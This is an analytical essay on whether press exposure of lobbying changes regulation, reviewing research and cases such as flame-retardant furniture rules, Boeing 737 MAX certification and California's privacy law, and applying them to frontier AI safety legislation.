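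Attention can also rise suddenly, as it did in January 2012 when websites went dark to protest against SOPA and PIPA, two bills to strengthen property rights on the internet. According to an abstract in Lewis (2017), *How the sausage is made*, Matter and Stutzer compared legislators' public positions before and after the blackout to see whether attention changed the influence of donors. Balles and colleagues count this among the studies that found it did. The blackout is a useful precedent for technology policy but a poor one for journalism, because the attention came from outside lobbying by websites with a stake in the outcome.

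### Companies after a local newspaper closes

The studies of Congress don't cover what happens after a bill passes. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examines whether companies are more likely to break existing rules when no local reporters cover them. It uses federal records of 26,450 violations at the factories, shops and offices of publicly traded companies from 2000 to 2017. The study compares violations before and after 33 daily newspapers closed between 2003 and 2015, affecting 1,357 of these facilities.

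The study compared the change at each facility with the change over the same years at facilities in places that had not lost a newspaper. In the three years after a closure, violations rose 1.1 percent and penalties rose 15.2 percent. The effect was concentrated in counties with few newspapers and at larger companies, which reporters cover more. If a declining local economy had caused both the closures and the violations, it should presumably have affected small companies in the same towns too.

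Heese and colleagues also used the spread of the website Craigslist, whose free classified ads took income from newspapers. Its arrival made newspaper closures more likely, and the closures it caused were followed by more violations. This helps rule out local misconduct as a cause of the closures, as long as Craigslist didn't affect misconduct in some other way.

The percentages are hard to interpret because the average facility has only 0.16 violations a year, and most have none in any given year. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every number before taking logarithms. For violations, the result is very roughly one extra recorded violation a year for every 70 facilities. For penalties, the percentage depends partly on the arbitrary choice to add one dollar rather than, say, a thousand, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the 15.2 percent figure.

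Another problem is that the records contain only violations that the authorities caught, so an increase could mean that companies behaved worse or that regulators looked harder. Heese and colleagues found no significant change in workplace safety inspections after newspaper closures, and toxic releases rose by about 18 percent among 862 facilities that report them. Both findings suggest that conduct did get worse. If newspapers also help regulators find violations, the true increase could be larger than the records show.

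The comparison with AI companies is loose. *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On*, a study of local newspaper decline and corporate social responsibility, reports that journalists thought national newspapers, financial analysts and rating agencies could partly replace local monitoring. The largest AI developers already get much national attention, so losing one local newspaper would matter less to them than to a chemical plant. Their compliance with safety law may still need scrutiny after the law has passed, as the plant's does, and hardly any national reporters will want to spend months on an audit report.

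### Counting journalism's successes

Journalists usually judge their influence more directly, by listing what happened after a story. *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), by the news economist James Hamilton, draws on entries to the annual awards of Investigative Reporters and Editors, an American journalists' association. Entrants describe the results of their work, including hearings, resignations and new laws. The entries are a rare record of thousands of investigations, many of which few people outside their own city would remember.

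But reporters choose which stories to enter for prizes, and a story that got someone fired is a more attractive entry than one that officials ignored. Suppose reporters complete 1,000 investigations, and 50 lead to a new law. They enter 40 of those 50 for a prize, but only 160 of the other 950. One in five entries then led to a law, compared with one in 20 investigations overall. Anyone who treated the entries as typical would overestimate the press's success rate by a factor of four.

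The entrants also decide what counts as a result. A reporter may sincerely credit the story for a hearing that the committee had already planned, or for a resignation that was coming anyway. Early deadlines lead to undercounting, because a contest that closes soon after publication will miss a law that passes two years later. It will also miss any repeal of that law. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

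The same bias affects the usual arguments about the press. Lists of great investigations contain the ones people still talk about, and a story that changed nothing is much less likely to be included. To find out how often stories that expose lobbying actually change the rules, a researcher would have to start with every such story that a group of newsrooms published in a given year and follow them all long enough to see the outcome.

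### Lobbying that never reaches a recorded vote

Except for "The Treason of the Senate", these studies measure the amount of coverage, not whether it revealed hidden influence. More articles about a representative might include an investigation of a lobbyist, but they will also include reports on ribbon cuttings and election previews. The studies therefore don't show whether proof of a secret payment does more to change a rule than a warning about a dangerous technology. A steady supply of ordinary news might matter more than any single exposé, because it makes the next exposé seem likely to reach voters.

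These studies also depend heavily on recorded votes. Balles and colleagues used only votes on final passage, and note that earlier research found amendments to be important for special interests. By the final vote, a lobbyist's clause may be one sentence in a long bill that most members support for other reasons, so the lobbyist can win without any member casting an unusual vote. The committee meeting where someone proposed the clause would be more informative, but there may be no record of who wrote the clause.

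This problem is worse for frontier AI because so much of its regulation happens outside legislatures. Officials and company engineers work out technical standards that define an adequate safety test, and presidents can change federal policy by executive order. Balles and colleagues cite research by Djourelova and Durante, who found that presidents tend to sign unpopular executive orders just before predictable news events that will distract the public, though only when the other party holds some power in Congress. This suggests that presidents try to avoid coverage, but it doesn't show whether coverage would have changed the orders.

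A study of votes would miss the confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026, or a preemption clause that a senator removed from a bill before introducing it. If a newspaper story persuaded the senator to remove the clause, the press would have changed the bill without affecting any recorded vote.

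## Public attention, lobbying success and opinion about AI

Researchers can avoid relying on recorded votes by asking lobbyists what they want and checking later whether they got it. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues did this in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), following 98 US federal policy issues from 1999 to 2002. They chose the issues by asking lobbyists what they had most recently lobbied Congress about, according to a review in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010). The sample therefore included obscure issues, most of which a sample drawn from news coverage would have missed.

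Sixty percent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. The side with more lobbyists, larger donations and bigger budgets won only half the time, according to the University of North Carolina magazine Endeavors. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

Companies that lobby are not necessarily wasting their money, though. Wealthy groups often lobby on both sides of an issue, so some of their spending cancels out. Money also buys a place in the debate, and the concerns of the poor hardly reach Congress, according to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Most importantly, groups that defended existing policy usually had an easy time and often didn't need to mobilise. Yackee (2010) points out that Baumgartner and colleagues also count blocking a change as influence. Existing policy may already suit the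 groups that won earlier fights, so a company could have great influence and little reason to lobby.

Four years is also a short time for policy to change. Policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two, and the Progressive Policy Institute, another think tank, suggests a longer study might have found a success rate above 50 percent. When policy did change, it tended to change a lot.

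In Congress, the status quo favours companies that want no federal rules on frontier AI, because supporters of a safety law have to get one passed. But California, New York and Illinois already have safety laws, and a company that wants those overridden needs Congress to act. Exposing industry lobbying should therefore be more likely to stop a federal preemption bill than to get a new audit requirement passed.

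### The defeat of a trade treaty

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement would have set stricter international standards for enforcing intellectual property rights. Business groups strongly supported it, and the European Union signed it. A small number of citizen groups then started a campaign that stopped the EU from ratifying it, even though the treaty's opponents had few material resources (Dür and Mateo, 2014).

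Farrand (2015) credits rising salience for the European Parliament's rejection of an agreement it had fully supported two years earlier. Public attention was one of several causes. Crespy and Parks, in *The connection between parliamentary and extra-parliamentary opposition in the EU*, describe how digital rights groups built coalitions with opponents inside Parliament and how street protests then helped those opponents. Five parliamentary committees had also found serious flaws in the agreement. Jan Philipp Albrecht, one of its opponents in Parliament, told DW that the protests had pressured the major parties to take a position. He was celebrating a victory and had good reason to share the credit with citizens, but his account is consistent with the others.

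The treaty is an encouraging precedent because its subject was technical and its supporters were rich. But its opponents were defending the status quo and needed Parliament to vote no only once. Supporters of a frontier AI law have to get a majority to agree on its text and then protect each clause from amendment. The campaign against the treaty, like the website blackout over SOPA and PIPA, was outside lobbying rather than journalism.

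Research on public opinion and lobbying tends to miss the technical standards that officials write after a law passes. For example, *With a Little Help from the People?* (Rasmussen, Mäder and Reher, 2018) compared public opinion with advocates' success on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It took the issues from opinion surveys and the advocates' positions from news coverage, and technical guidance seldom appears in either.

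*Policy Influence* examined whether lobbying coalitions got what they wanted in a random sample of rules written by US government agencies. It found little evidence that public pressure campaigns directly made coalitions more successful. However, the campaigns made members of Congress more likely to get involved, and coalitions that mobilised more legislators did better. Groups don't choose at random which rules to campaign on, so the comparison may miss some of the campaigns' direct effect. The study still suggests that public anger will have more influence over an agency's testing standards if a legislator takes up the cause.

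### What readers of a bank scandal want

Public attention helps regulation only if people who hear about a scandal want stricter rules. In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee tested whether they do in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They surveyed 27,673 people online in early 2020, and about 17,500 returned for the main experiment.

Each participant read one mock news article based on real coverage. The control group read about ordinary business at a non-bank company, such as Office Depot in the United States. Five other groups read about a real scandal at a large bank in their own country, such as Wells Fargo's predatory treatment of its customers, and each group read a different version. One version described only the scandal, one added a left-wing party's reaction, one added a right-wing party's reaction, and one told a victim's story.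 The fifth attributed the scandal to the banks' power over government, including the revolving door, in which people move between government posts and jobs in the industries those posts regulate.

Participants then rated six statements, such as that bank executives who take excessive risks should face jail, or that governments should not regulate bankers' bonuses. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5, with higher numbers for stricter regulation. All five scandal articles raised the score, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. The effect is real but small. A rise of 0.10 equals about 13 percent of a standard deviation, the same change as if one reader in ten moved up a whole point and the rest didn't move.

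The article about the banks' political influence did not do significantly better than the plain account of the scandal. This may discourage reporters who expect lobbying to anger readers more than the harm itself. But every version included the harm, so the experiment didn't test a story about influence alone.

The effect was statistically significant in Australia, France, Germany and the United States, but not in Switzerland or the United Kingdom. A repeat of the test later in 2020 used a different bank and a different scandal in each country, and only the version about political influence. The overall effect fell to 0.06. It was significant in Australia, France and the United Kingdom, but not in Germany, Switzerland or the United States.

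Culpepper and his colleagues think the Swiss results reflect greater trust in big banks, so a scandal had less hostility to activate. They attribute the lack of an American effect in the second test partly to the heated election campaign of September 2020. They proposed both explanations after seeing the results, so the explanations deserve less weight. If the second is right, a lobbying scandal is less likely to matter in an election year, because real newspaper stories also have to compete with the campaign.

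Other features of the experiment probably make the effect larger than it would be outside a survey. Participants were given an article to read, while most people never see most investigations. They also gave their opinions right after reading, whereas a legislature may take months to vote.

### A technology scandal

*In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) reports a newer experiment that also measured salience. The researchers surveyed 3,986 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in 2023. Some read about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that gained access to private information on as many as 87 million Facebook users. The others read an article about an ordinary retailer.

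The scandal article raised support for regulating technology companies in all four countries, by 0.32 points on a five-point scale in the United States and 0.10 in the United Kingdom. People's ratings of how important the issue was to them personally rose more, by an average of 0.44 points. People on the right responded about as much as people on the left.

Participants also said how likely they were to sign a petition, join a protest, contact a representative or look for more information about technology policy. Their stated willingness rose overall and in Germany and the United States, but the changes in France and the United Kingdom were not statistically significant. Saying you will contact a representative is much easier than doing it, so these answers are weak evidence about political action.

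The article made people much angrier, and a statistical analysis attributes almost all of its effects to that anger. But the researchers randomly assigned the article, not the anger, so something that accompanied the anger, such as learning a shocking fact, could explain part of the result. The article also reported that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which may have angered readers as much as the misuse of data. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler acknowledge this problem and say they kept the detail because real news stories include such updates.

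This is the closest of these experiments to AI, and it makes it more plausible that one scandal can raise the salience of technology regulation. However, it concerned harm to a company's users, and readers can easily imagine being one of them. A secretly written amendment on model audits has no such obvious victim. The researchers also expect scandals involving politically active executives to divide people by party. Several of the best-known people in AI are large political donors, so an AI lobbying scandal could easily become a partisan argument.

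### Agreement, importance and votes

Most Americans already want more AI regulation. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, found that 74 percent said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69 percent a year earlier. Seventy percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent.

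The level of pessimism depends on the question asked. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a Bentley University and Gallup survey in which nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good. That share was well below Quinnipiac's figure, but it had also risen over the year. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that majorities think AI is advancing too quickly. Support for regulation also crosses party lines. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little.

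People can tell a pollster that they are concerned about an issue without thinking about it much. Gallup (2026) regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In July 2026, almost no one gave an answer in the category closest to AI, "Advancement of computers/technology", and the category did not exceed 1 percent in the earlier surveys that Gallup lists beside it. The figure may understate concern, because someone who fears losing a job to AI may have answered "unemployment". Even so, it is far below the 80 percent who told Quinnipiac that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI.

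Voting on the basis of AI policy is even more demanding. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), conducted for the November midterm elections, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined. Even people who name an issue as the most important may vote for their usual party.

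This difference would matter to the state senator whom the fictional developer Northmoor is lobbying. If 74 percent of the 300,000 voters in her district want more AI regulation, 222,000 people disagree with her amendment in principle. If only 1 percent of them would change their vote over it, she risks losing 2,220 votes, even if all of them hear the story. Northmoor's support is worth 3,000 votes to her, so she still sponsors the amendment. At 2 percent, she would risk losing 4,440 votes and would drop it. A scandal could therefore change the bill without winning regulation any new supporters, if it made a few more existing supporters care enough to change their vote.

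### From data centres to audit clauses

Opposition to data centres is much more intense than most opinion about AI. In a March survey for Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71 percent opposed a local data centre, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. Only 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant. By mid-August, a Heatmap Pro poll in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) found 75 percent of registered voters opposed. Politicians who support these projects have reason to worry, and if the anger spread to the companies' other activities, it could make a frontier safety amendment politically dangerous too.

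The Annenberg surveys are a good test of whether anger about data centres is turning into demand for AI regulation. Between the survey that ended in March and the one that ended in July, opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 percent. Over the same period, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 percent, and expectations about AI's effect on the country didn't change significantly. If the anger were having that effect, some of it should have shown up in those four months.

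However, the question about regulation only recorded which side people were on, so it couldn't detect changes in how much they cared. Someone who answered "too little" in March could have become furious by July and still given the same answer. The surveys are therefore good evidence that data centres didn't win new supporters for regulation, but they can't show whether existing supporters became more likely to base their vote on it.

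People's reasons for opposing data centres make a large spillover less likely. Half of the opponents in a follow-up Gallup survey cited the centres' use of resources such as water and energy. Others worried about pollution, traffic or higher bills. Concerns about AI itself accounted for only a small part of the opposition. In the Annenberg survey, heavy users of AI were far less negative about the technology than people who never used it, but they opposed local data centres almost as often.

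Legislators can also respond to these worries without acting on frontier safety. Refusing a permit satisfies people who don't want a data centre nearby, and New York and Texas have already paused permits for large ones. A law on teenagers' use of chatbots would address fears about children, and help for displaced workers would address some of the fear about jobs. The fictional senator could vote for all three, tell her voters that she stood up to the AI industry, and still leave Northmoor's self-auditing amendment in the safety bill.

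There is still a reasonable case that general anger will help. Voters can punish a politician for weakening an audit clause they don't understand, as long as a reporter or an opponent explains what happened. In *Banklash*, a story about one bank's misconduct raised a score that covered bonuses, tax avoidance and the revolving door, so disapproval of an industry may extend to rules that have little to do with the original offence. Culpepper and his colleagues also say that views on technical subjects are easier to change because most people haven't settled them. More than half of the adults in Quinnipiac's poll said they knew just some or hardly anything about AI. Industry advertising can also take advantage of these unsettled views.

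Popular causes can also help unpopular or obscure clauses pass. A sponsor could add independent audits to a popular child-safety bill. Northmoor's lobbyist could get preemption added to the same bill, and public anger about children's safety would then help pass a clause that weakens frontier regulation. A reporter could make the most difference in this situation, because the bill's supporters may not know the clause is there.

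Public concern about AI probably influences some parts of frontier law much more than others. It should help most in deciding whether to have a safety law at all, or whether Congress should override one that a state has passed. It is harder to bring to bear on audit requirements, though a newspaper can explain in a sentence that a company wants to check its own safety. It is harder still to apply to the computing threshold that decides which models a law covers. Raising that threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations would exempt every model trained with an amount between the two, and hardly any voters could judge whether that was sensible. The threshold therefore remains a matter of quiet politics, even though AI as a subject no longer is.

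## Cases in other industries where a rule changed after exposure

Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case by checking whether events happened in the right order and whether the evidence linking them fits the claim. The researcher also looks for other causes that could have produced the same result without the reporting. All three cases below ended in a new rule, so they can show how exposure may have worked but not how often it works.

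### Flame retardants in furniture

In 1975 California began requiring the foam in upholstered furniture to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds, under a standard called Technical Bulletin 117. Adding flame-retardant chemicals was the cheapest way to comply, and large manufacturers increasingly used treated foam in furniture they sold across North America. Researchers later found the chemicals in house dust and children's blood, and linked some to cancer and impaired fertility. *Oversight Hearing on State Furniture Flammability Standards* (Wieckowski, 2012), a memo to a California Assembly committee, lists five bills on flame retardants that failed between 2007 and 2011. The last, SB 147, would have let manufacturers pass a test with a smouldering source instead of a flame.

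Much of the opposition came from Citizens for Fire Safety, which described itself as a coalition of fire professionals, doctors, community activists and others. "Playing With Fire", a four-part series the Chicago Tribune ran in May 2012, showed that the group's only members were the world's three largest makers of flame retardants (Callahan, Roe and Hawthorne, 2012, reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes as *Finalist*). From 2008 to 2010 the group took in about $17 million, all from members' dues and interest, and spent most of it on lobbying and politics.

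The group's best-known witness was David Heimbach, a burn surgeon from Seattle. In 2011 he told California legislators about a seven-week-old girl who had died after a candle set fire to her untreated pillow. He had told similar stories about a nine-week-old in California and a six-week-old in Alaska. None of these infants existed as he described them. When reporters challenged him, Heimbach said he hadn't been under oath. He later said, through his lawyer, that he had changed the facts to protect patients' privacy. The group paid him $240,000 in 2010 and 2011, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *American Chemistry Council lied about lobbying role on flame retardants, consultant says*.

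The reporters found all of this without a leak, and they explained their methods in a questionnaire for the Association of Health Care Journalists. Patricia Callahan identified the group's backers from public tax records and lobbying disclosures. She also heard Heimbach tell his story at an obscure hearing, then found his other testimony, in which he described different babies. He said they had all died at his Seattle hospital, so Sam Roe searched 16 years of county medical examiner records and found no such death. The candle in his story mattered because California's standard used a candle-like flame.

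On June 18, six weeks after the first article, Governor Jerry Brown ordered state agencies to revise the standard. In July, Senator Richard Durbin called the series "an eye-opener" as he opened a hearing, according to the transcript in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Are Consumers Adequately Protected from Flammability of Upholstered Furniture?* (2013). At the end of August, the three companies cut their ties with Citizens for Fire Safety, and its website came down.

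That change of conduct was smaller than it appeared. Hawthorne and Roe reported in *Makers of flame retardants cut ties with industry front group* that the companies were moving their lobbying to the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group. Andy Igrejas, who ran a coalition of environmental and health groups, called the break with Citizens for Fire Safety "purely cosmetic". Grant Gillham, the former head of Citizens for Fire Safety, later told the Center for Public Integrity that the council had helped to create the group. He also said he was told not to reveal his connection with the industry when he interviewed for the job in the council's Sacramento offices. Gillham had fallen out with the council by then, but he supplied calendar entries, emails and strategy documents. The council admitted coordinating with the group but denied supporting it.

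The change to the text was more substantial. The new standard, TB 117-2013, dropped the open-flame test and required furniture to resist smouldering cigarettes, a much more common cause of furniture fires. Manufacturers could meet the standard without flame retardants, but it didn't ban the chemicals, and shops could sell off old stock. The Chicago Tribune's *Judge tosses challenge to flame retardant rules* (2014) reports that Chemtura, one of the three companies, sued to block the standard and that a judge dismissed the case in August 2014. The ruling allowed California to enforce the standard, but it isn't evidence that the state enforced it well. The change has lasted, and in December 2020 Congress made TB 117-2013 a national standard, according to the Federal Register (2021).

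### Who else wanted a new furniture standard

The order of events fits the claim that the series changed the rule, but there are several rival causes, including health research. Brown justified his order with studies of toddlers, women's breast tissue and firefighters in *Governor Brown Directs State Agencies to Revise Flammability Standards* (Office of Governor Edmund G. Brown Jr., 2012), which does not mention the Tribune. A scholarly paper, *Pruning chemicals from the green building landscape*, also credits exposure studies with contributing to the revision. Governors seldom say that a newspaper made them act, so the omission is weak evidence that the series had no influence. Some of the research was also already several years old. The toddler study dated from 2008, and bills had failed in each year from 2009 to 2011.

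Furniture makers' support for the change is a better rival explanation. The California Department of Consumer Affairs' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2013) says the new standard was based on a voluntary one that associations of furniture manufacturers, retailers, and foam and textile companies had jointly recommended. Between 80 and 85 percent of American manufacturers already complied with the voluntary standard. They also gained a new reason to want the change in October 2011, when California added chlorinated tris, then the main flame retardant in furniture foam, to its list of chemicals known to cause cancer. From October 2012, products that could expose people to harmful amounts had to carry a warning, so a sofa labeled as meeting the fire standard might also have needed a label saying that it could cause cancer.

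The administration may also have been planning a revision before the series appeared. A sixth bill, introduced in 2012, would have required the smoulder test, but its author asked the Assembly committee not to hear it. If she asked because the governor's staff had promised before May 6 to act, the series deserves much less credit. Dated memos from the governor's office could show whether and when the staff made that promise.

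Mark Leno, the state senator who had sponsored four of the failed bills, told the Tribune that its series broke a long deadlock. He had been close to every stage of the fight, but the newspaper had helped his cause, so the failure of SB 147 is more useful evidence. Heimbach told his story about the seven-week-old girl to oppose a 2011 bill, presumably SB 147, that could have reduced the use of flame retardants. The governor ordered a similar revision the following year. The series had removed an argument that probably helped defeat the earlier proposal. Together with the furniture makers' support and the older science, this suggests that some revision was likely eventually and that the Tribune made it happen sooner.

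The furniture makers may also explain why the change lasted. Once they could sell sofas without the chemicals, they had little reason to help the chemical companies bring back the old test. This fits the earlier prediction that a rule can last after press attention fades when another industry benefits from it.

The dispute about whether flame retardants work lasted much longer than the dispute about who funded the group. By June 2012 a lobbyist was giving California legislators slides about a new paper by Matthew Blais, a scientist who advised the American Chemistry Council. The paper concluded that flame retardants gave families more time to escape a fire. Roe analysed the laboratory data and found that Blais's main evidence was a result his colleagues had rejected as an outlier after setting fire to 79 pieces of mock furniture. A fabric Blais called common in furniture came from a supplier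 of theatre curtains.

Few newsrooms could do that analysis, and the companies kept arguing that the chemicals worked until at least the 2014 court case. Citizens for Fire Safety, by contrast, lasted less than four months after the Tribune identified its members, because it couldn't use an expert to rebut a membership list. This supports Shapiro's point that an interest group can answer evidence about a product with its own expert.

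### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to inspect every part of a new airliner, so it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing's employees did this for the 737 MAX. In October 2018 one of the jets crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

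A week after the second crash, Dominic Gates of the Seattle Times reported that the software on the finished aircraft could move the tail more than four times as far as Boeing's safety analysis stated. He also reported that FAA managers had urged their engineers to hand over more of the assessment to Boeing. His sources, current and former engineers who knew the analysis, could explain which part of the process had failed. That would have been very hard to work out from public records.

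That October the New York Times reported that Boeing had lobbied for provisions in a 2018 aviation act that weakened the government's role in approving new aircraft. The provisions took up a few paragraphs of a bill more than 400 pages long. The Senate passed the bill 93 to 6, and President Trump signed it 24 days before the first crash. This was the kind of quiet politics Culpepper describes, and a researcher could not have detected it from the votes on final passage.

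In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve the company employees who do safety work on its behalf, managers face penalties for pressuring them, and manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. Companies still do much of the checking. The act was part of the same spending law that made California's furniture standard national. Like Boeing in 2018, backers of a reform can use a bill that Congress has to pass.

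The deaths are by far the most important alternative explanation for the rule change. Regulators around the world had grounded the 737 MAX before Gates's article appeared, and Congress would certainly have investigated without it. House investigators could demand Boeing's internal documents, and they spent 18 months on the case. The 2018 vote shows how little resistance Boeing met before anyone had died in one of the jets.

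Gates had put his findings to Boeing and the FAA several days before the second crash. Because of that crash, it is impossible to know what his article would have achieved after a single accident that many people still blamed on the airline and its pilots. At most, the two newspapers probably affected what Congress tried to fix. Early coverage had concentrated on the software and on pilot training, and legislators could have stopped there. Gates gave them reasons to look at who had approved the software, and the New York Times showed them that they had recently voted to make the problem worse. But the House investigators might well have reached both points themselves. To credit the newspapers with a particular clause, we would need evidence from the people who drafted it.

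The results at the other levels are mixed. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. The FAA took over the final check on each new 737 MAX, then gave part of that work back to Boeing in September 2025. In December 2022, after Boeing lobbied for the change, Congress lifted a deadline in the 2020 act that would have required new cockpit alerts on two later versions of the jet, but attached some safety conditions. The main reform survived, but even after 346 deaths Boeing won a concession on a technical clause within two years.

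### California's privacy law

A 2017 California bill, AB 375, would have stopped internet providers from selling customers' browsing histories without permission. It stalled that September after telecoms and technology companies lobbied against it. The following June, the legislature reused the bill number for the broadest consumer privacy law in the United States, which passed both houses with no votes against it.

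Between those dates, on March 17, 2018, the New York Times and the Observer in London published their reports on Cambridge Analytica. Most of the Facebook users whose data the consultancy obtained were friends of people who had taken a personality quiz, and had never taken it themselves. Christopher Wylie, a former employee, gave the reporters documents and let them use his name. Facebook had known about the problem since 2015 but had not told the people affected.

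Facebook's opposition to a California privacy measure was already on the public record when the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, so the scandal did not expose its lobbying. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, was collecting signatures to put the measure on the November 2018 ballot, and Facebook, Google, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon had each given $200,000 to the committee opposing him. The scandal made Facebook's donation embarrassing. On April 11, while Mark Zuckerberg was testifying to Congress, Facebook announced that it would stop funding the committee. The other companies' campaign continued, and Amazon, Microsoft and Uber later contributed to it.

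Mactaggart submitted about 629,000 signatures in May, when he needed roughly 366,000. He then offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed an acceptable law by June 28, the last day he could do so. Legislators drafted one in about a week, and Brown signed it on the day of the deadline.

The companies disliked the law but had good reasons to prefer it to the ballot measure. The law gave consumers much less power to sue, and the legislature could amend it by an ordinary majority, whereas changing the ballot measure would have required a large supermajority. Legislators who would have let a privacy bill die in committee in 2017 were now choosing between two privacy laws, because if they did nothing, voters would decide in November.

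The ballot measure is therefore the main alternative cause. It explains why the law passed on June 28 and why its text resembled Mactaggart's proposal. He had launched the measure before the scandal and had the money to collect signatures without help from the news. The European Union's new data protection law had also taken effect in May, so many companies were already adapting their systems. The scandal probably made the measure look more likely to win, which gave the companies a stronger reason to settle. The timing of Facebook's withdrawal supports this, although the company may have been more worried about Congress than about California.

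The Guardian's December 2015 report on Cambridge Analytica is an unusually good comparison. It covered the essentials while the consultancy was working for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign, and little happened. No whistleblower was telling his story on television then, and no Californian vote was approaching. However, the consultancy had also not yet worked for Donald Trump's winning campaign, so the absence of a vote was only one of several differences.

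The law has lasted and become stronger. Industry groups sought amendments soon after it passed, and Mactaggart responded with another ballot measure, which voters approved in November 2020. It created a privacy agency and limited the legislature's power to weaken the law. Mactaggart had the money and organisation to protect the law long after the scandal had left the news. In August 2022 the state's attorney general obtained the first public penalty under the law, a $1.2 million settlement from the cosmetics retailer Sephora.

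### Conditions the cases share

Four conditions recur in these cases, though some are much weaker in one case than in another.

| Condition | Flame retardants | Aircraft certification | California privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deception reporters could name | Front group and invented infants | Safety analysis that understated the software's power | Data taken from people who hadn't agreed |
| A decision already pending | Reform proposals, but no deadline | None until the jet was grounded | Ballot measure, with a June 28 deadline |
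| Someone ready to act | Leno, health scientists and furniture makers | House investigators and victims' families | Mactaggart |
| Visible victims | Toddlers with chemicals in their blood | 346 people killed | Up to 87 million Facebook users |

The speed of reform seems to depend most on whether a decision is pending. California's legislature acted about three months after the Cambridge Analytica reports. The furniture standard took 18 months from the first article to final approval, and the aviation act took 21 months from Gates's story, despite the deaths. With a deadline, companies also can't simply wait for people to lose interest.

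Fights over frontier AI bills in state legislatures usually meet this condition. Bills have committee votes, the session has a last day, and the governor then has a limited time to sign or veto. If a newspaper reveals Northmoor's secret payments in the week of the committee vote, legislators can respond immediately when they vote. The same story may have much less effect if it appears while officials are drafting technical guidance with no deadline.

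Someone is usually ready to act as well. Bills on frontier AI have sponsors, campaign groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation support them, and part of the industry pays for the other side of the argument. But besides money and votes, the furniture makers brought a finished standard that most of them already met, so Brown's officials could adopt it with a few modifications. No comparable test of whether a frontier model is safe enough has years of routine use behind it. Legislators angry at Northmoor may know what they want to reject but have nothing workable to replace it with.

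Reporters can find a specific deception in only some AI lobbying fights. OpenAI's undisclosed funding of a coalition is one example, and it resembles Citizens for Fire Safety more than anything in the Boeing case. Much other AI lobbying is done openly or consists of technical advice, which leaves little to expose. Exposure can also come too late. The Tribune's May 2012 series used tax figures for the front group that ended in 2010. The group had helped defeat a California bill by a single vote in September 2007, three weeks after Gillham's job interview. A reporter who relied on tax records would have learned who paid for that campaign long after the vote. A secretly funded AI coalition could also finish its campaign within one legislative session, so a reporter would need lobbying disclosures or an inside source to expose it in time.

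Visible victims are the condition most often missing from fights over frontier AI regulation. The state laws are mainly meant to prevent disasters that would kill many people or cause a billion dollars of damage. Those disasters haven't happened, so journalists have no victims to interview. They can more easily report on teenagers harmed by chatbots and people living near data centres, but legislators can help those groups without changing any audit requirements.

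The flame-retardant case is the most encouraging here because its victims, like those of frontier AI, were hard to identify. No doctor could say that a particular sofa had given a particular child cancer. The most vivid victims in the debate were burned infants whom Heimbach had invented to defend the chemicals. When the Tribune proved he had made them up, readers had a reason to be angry even if they couldn't follow the toxicology. A proven lie about frontier AI might have a similar effect. But the Tribune's readers could also learn that toddlers had more of these chemicals in their blood than their parents did, and researchers have no comparable measurement of the risk a frontier model adds to anyone's life.

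## Cases in other industries where exposure failed or its effects were undone

Reporters can prove a deception, name the victims and find politicians ready to act, and still not get the rule changed, as happened with a 2016 American law on opioid shipments. Reporting on the tax software industry changed the rules, but a later government ended the most valuable result. After a Facebook employee leaked the company's internal research in 2021, the European Union finished a major law within about 13 months, while Congress passed nothing comparable.

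### The opioid enforcement law

Companies that ship opioids to American pharmacies must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and report suspicious orders. When the DEA suspects a violation, it normally gives the company at least 30 days to explain why it should keep its registration. In the worst cases, it can issue an immediate suspension order, which stops all the company's sales of controlled drugs. Before 2016, the DEA could do this only if it found an "imminent danger" to the public, a phrase the law didn't define.

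Congress supplied a definition in the *Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016*. The DEA now has to show "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious injury or drug abuse. The new standard could matter in places like Williamson, West Virginia, a town of 2,924 people where a distributor shipped 258,000 hydrocodone pills to one pharmacy in a single month. Those pills would probably harm someone eventually, but the DEA might struggle to prove that the threat was immediate.

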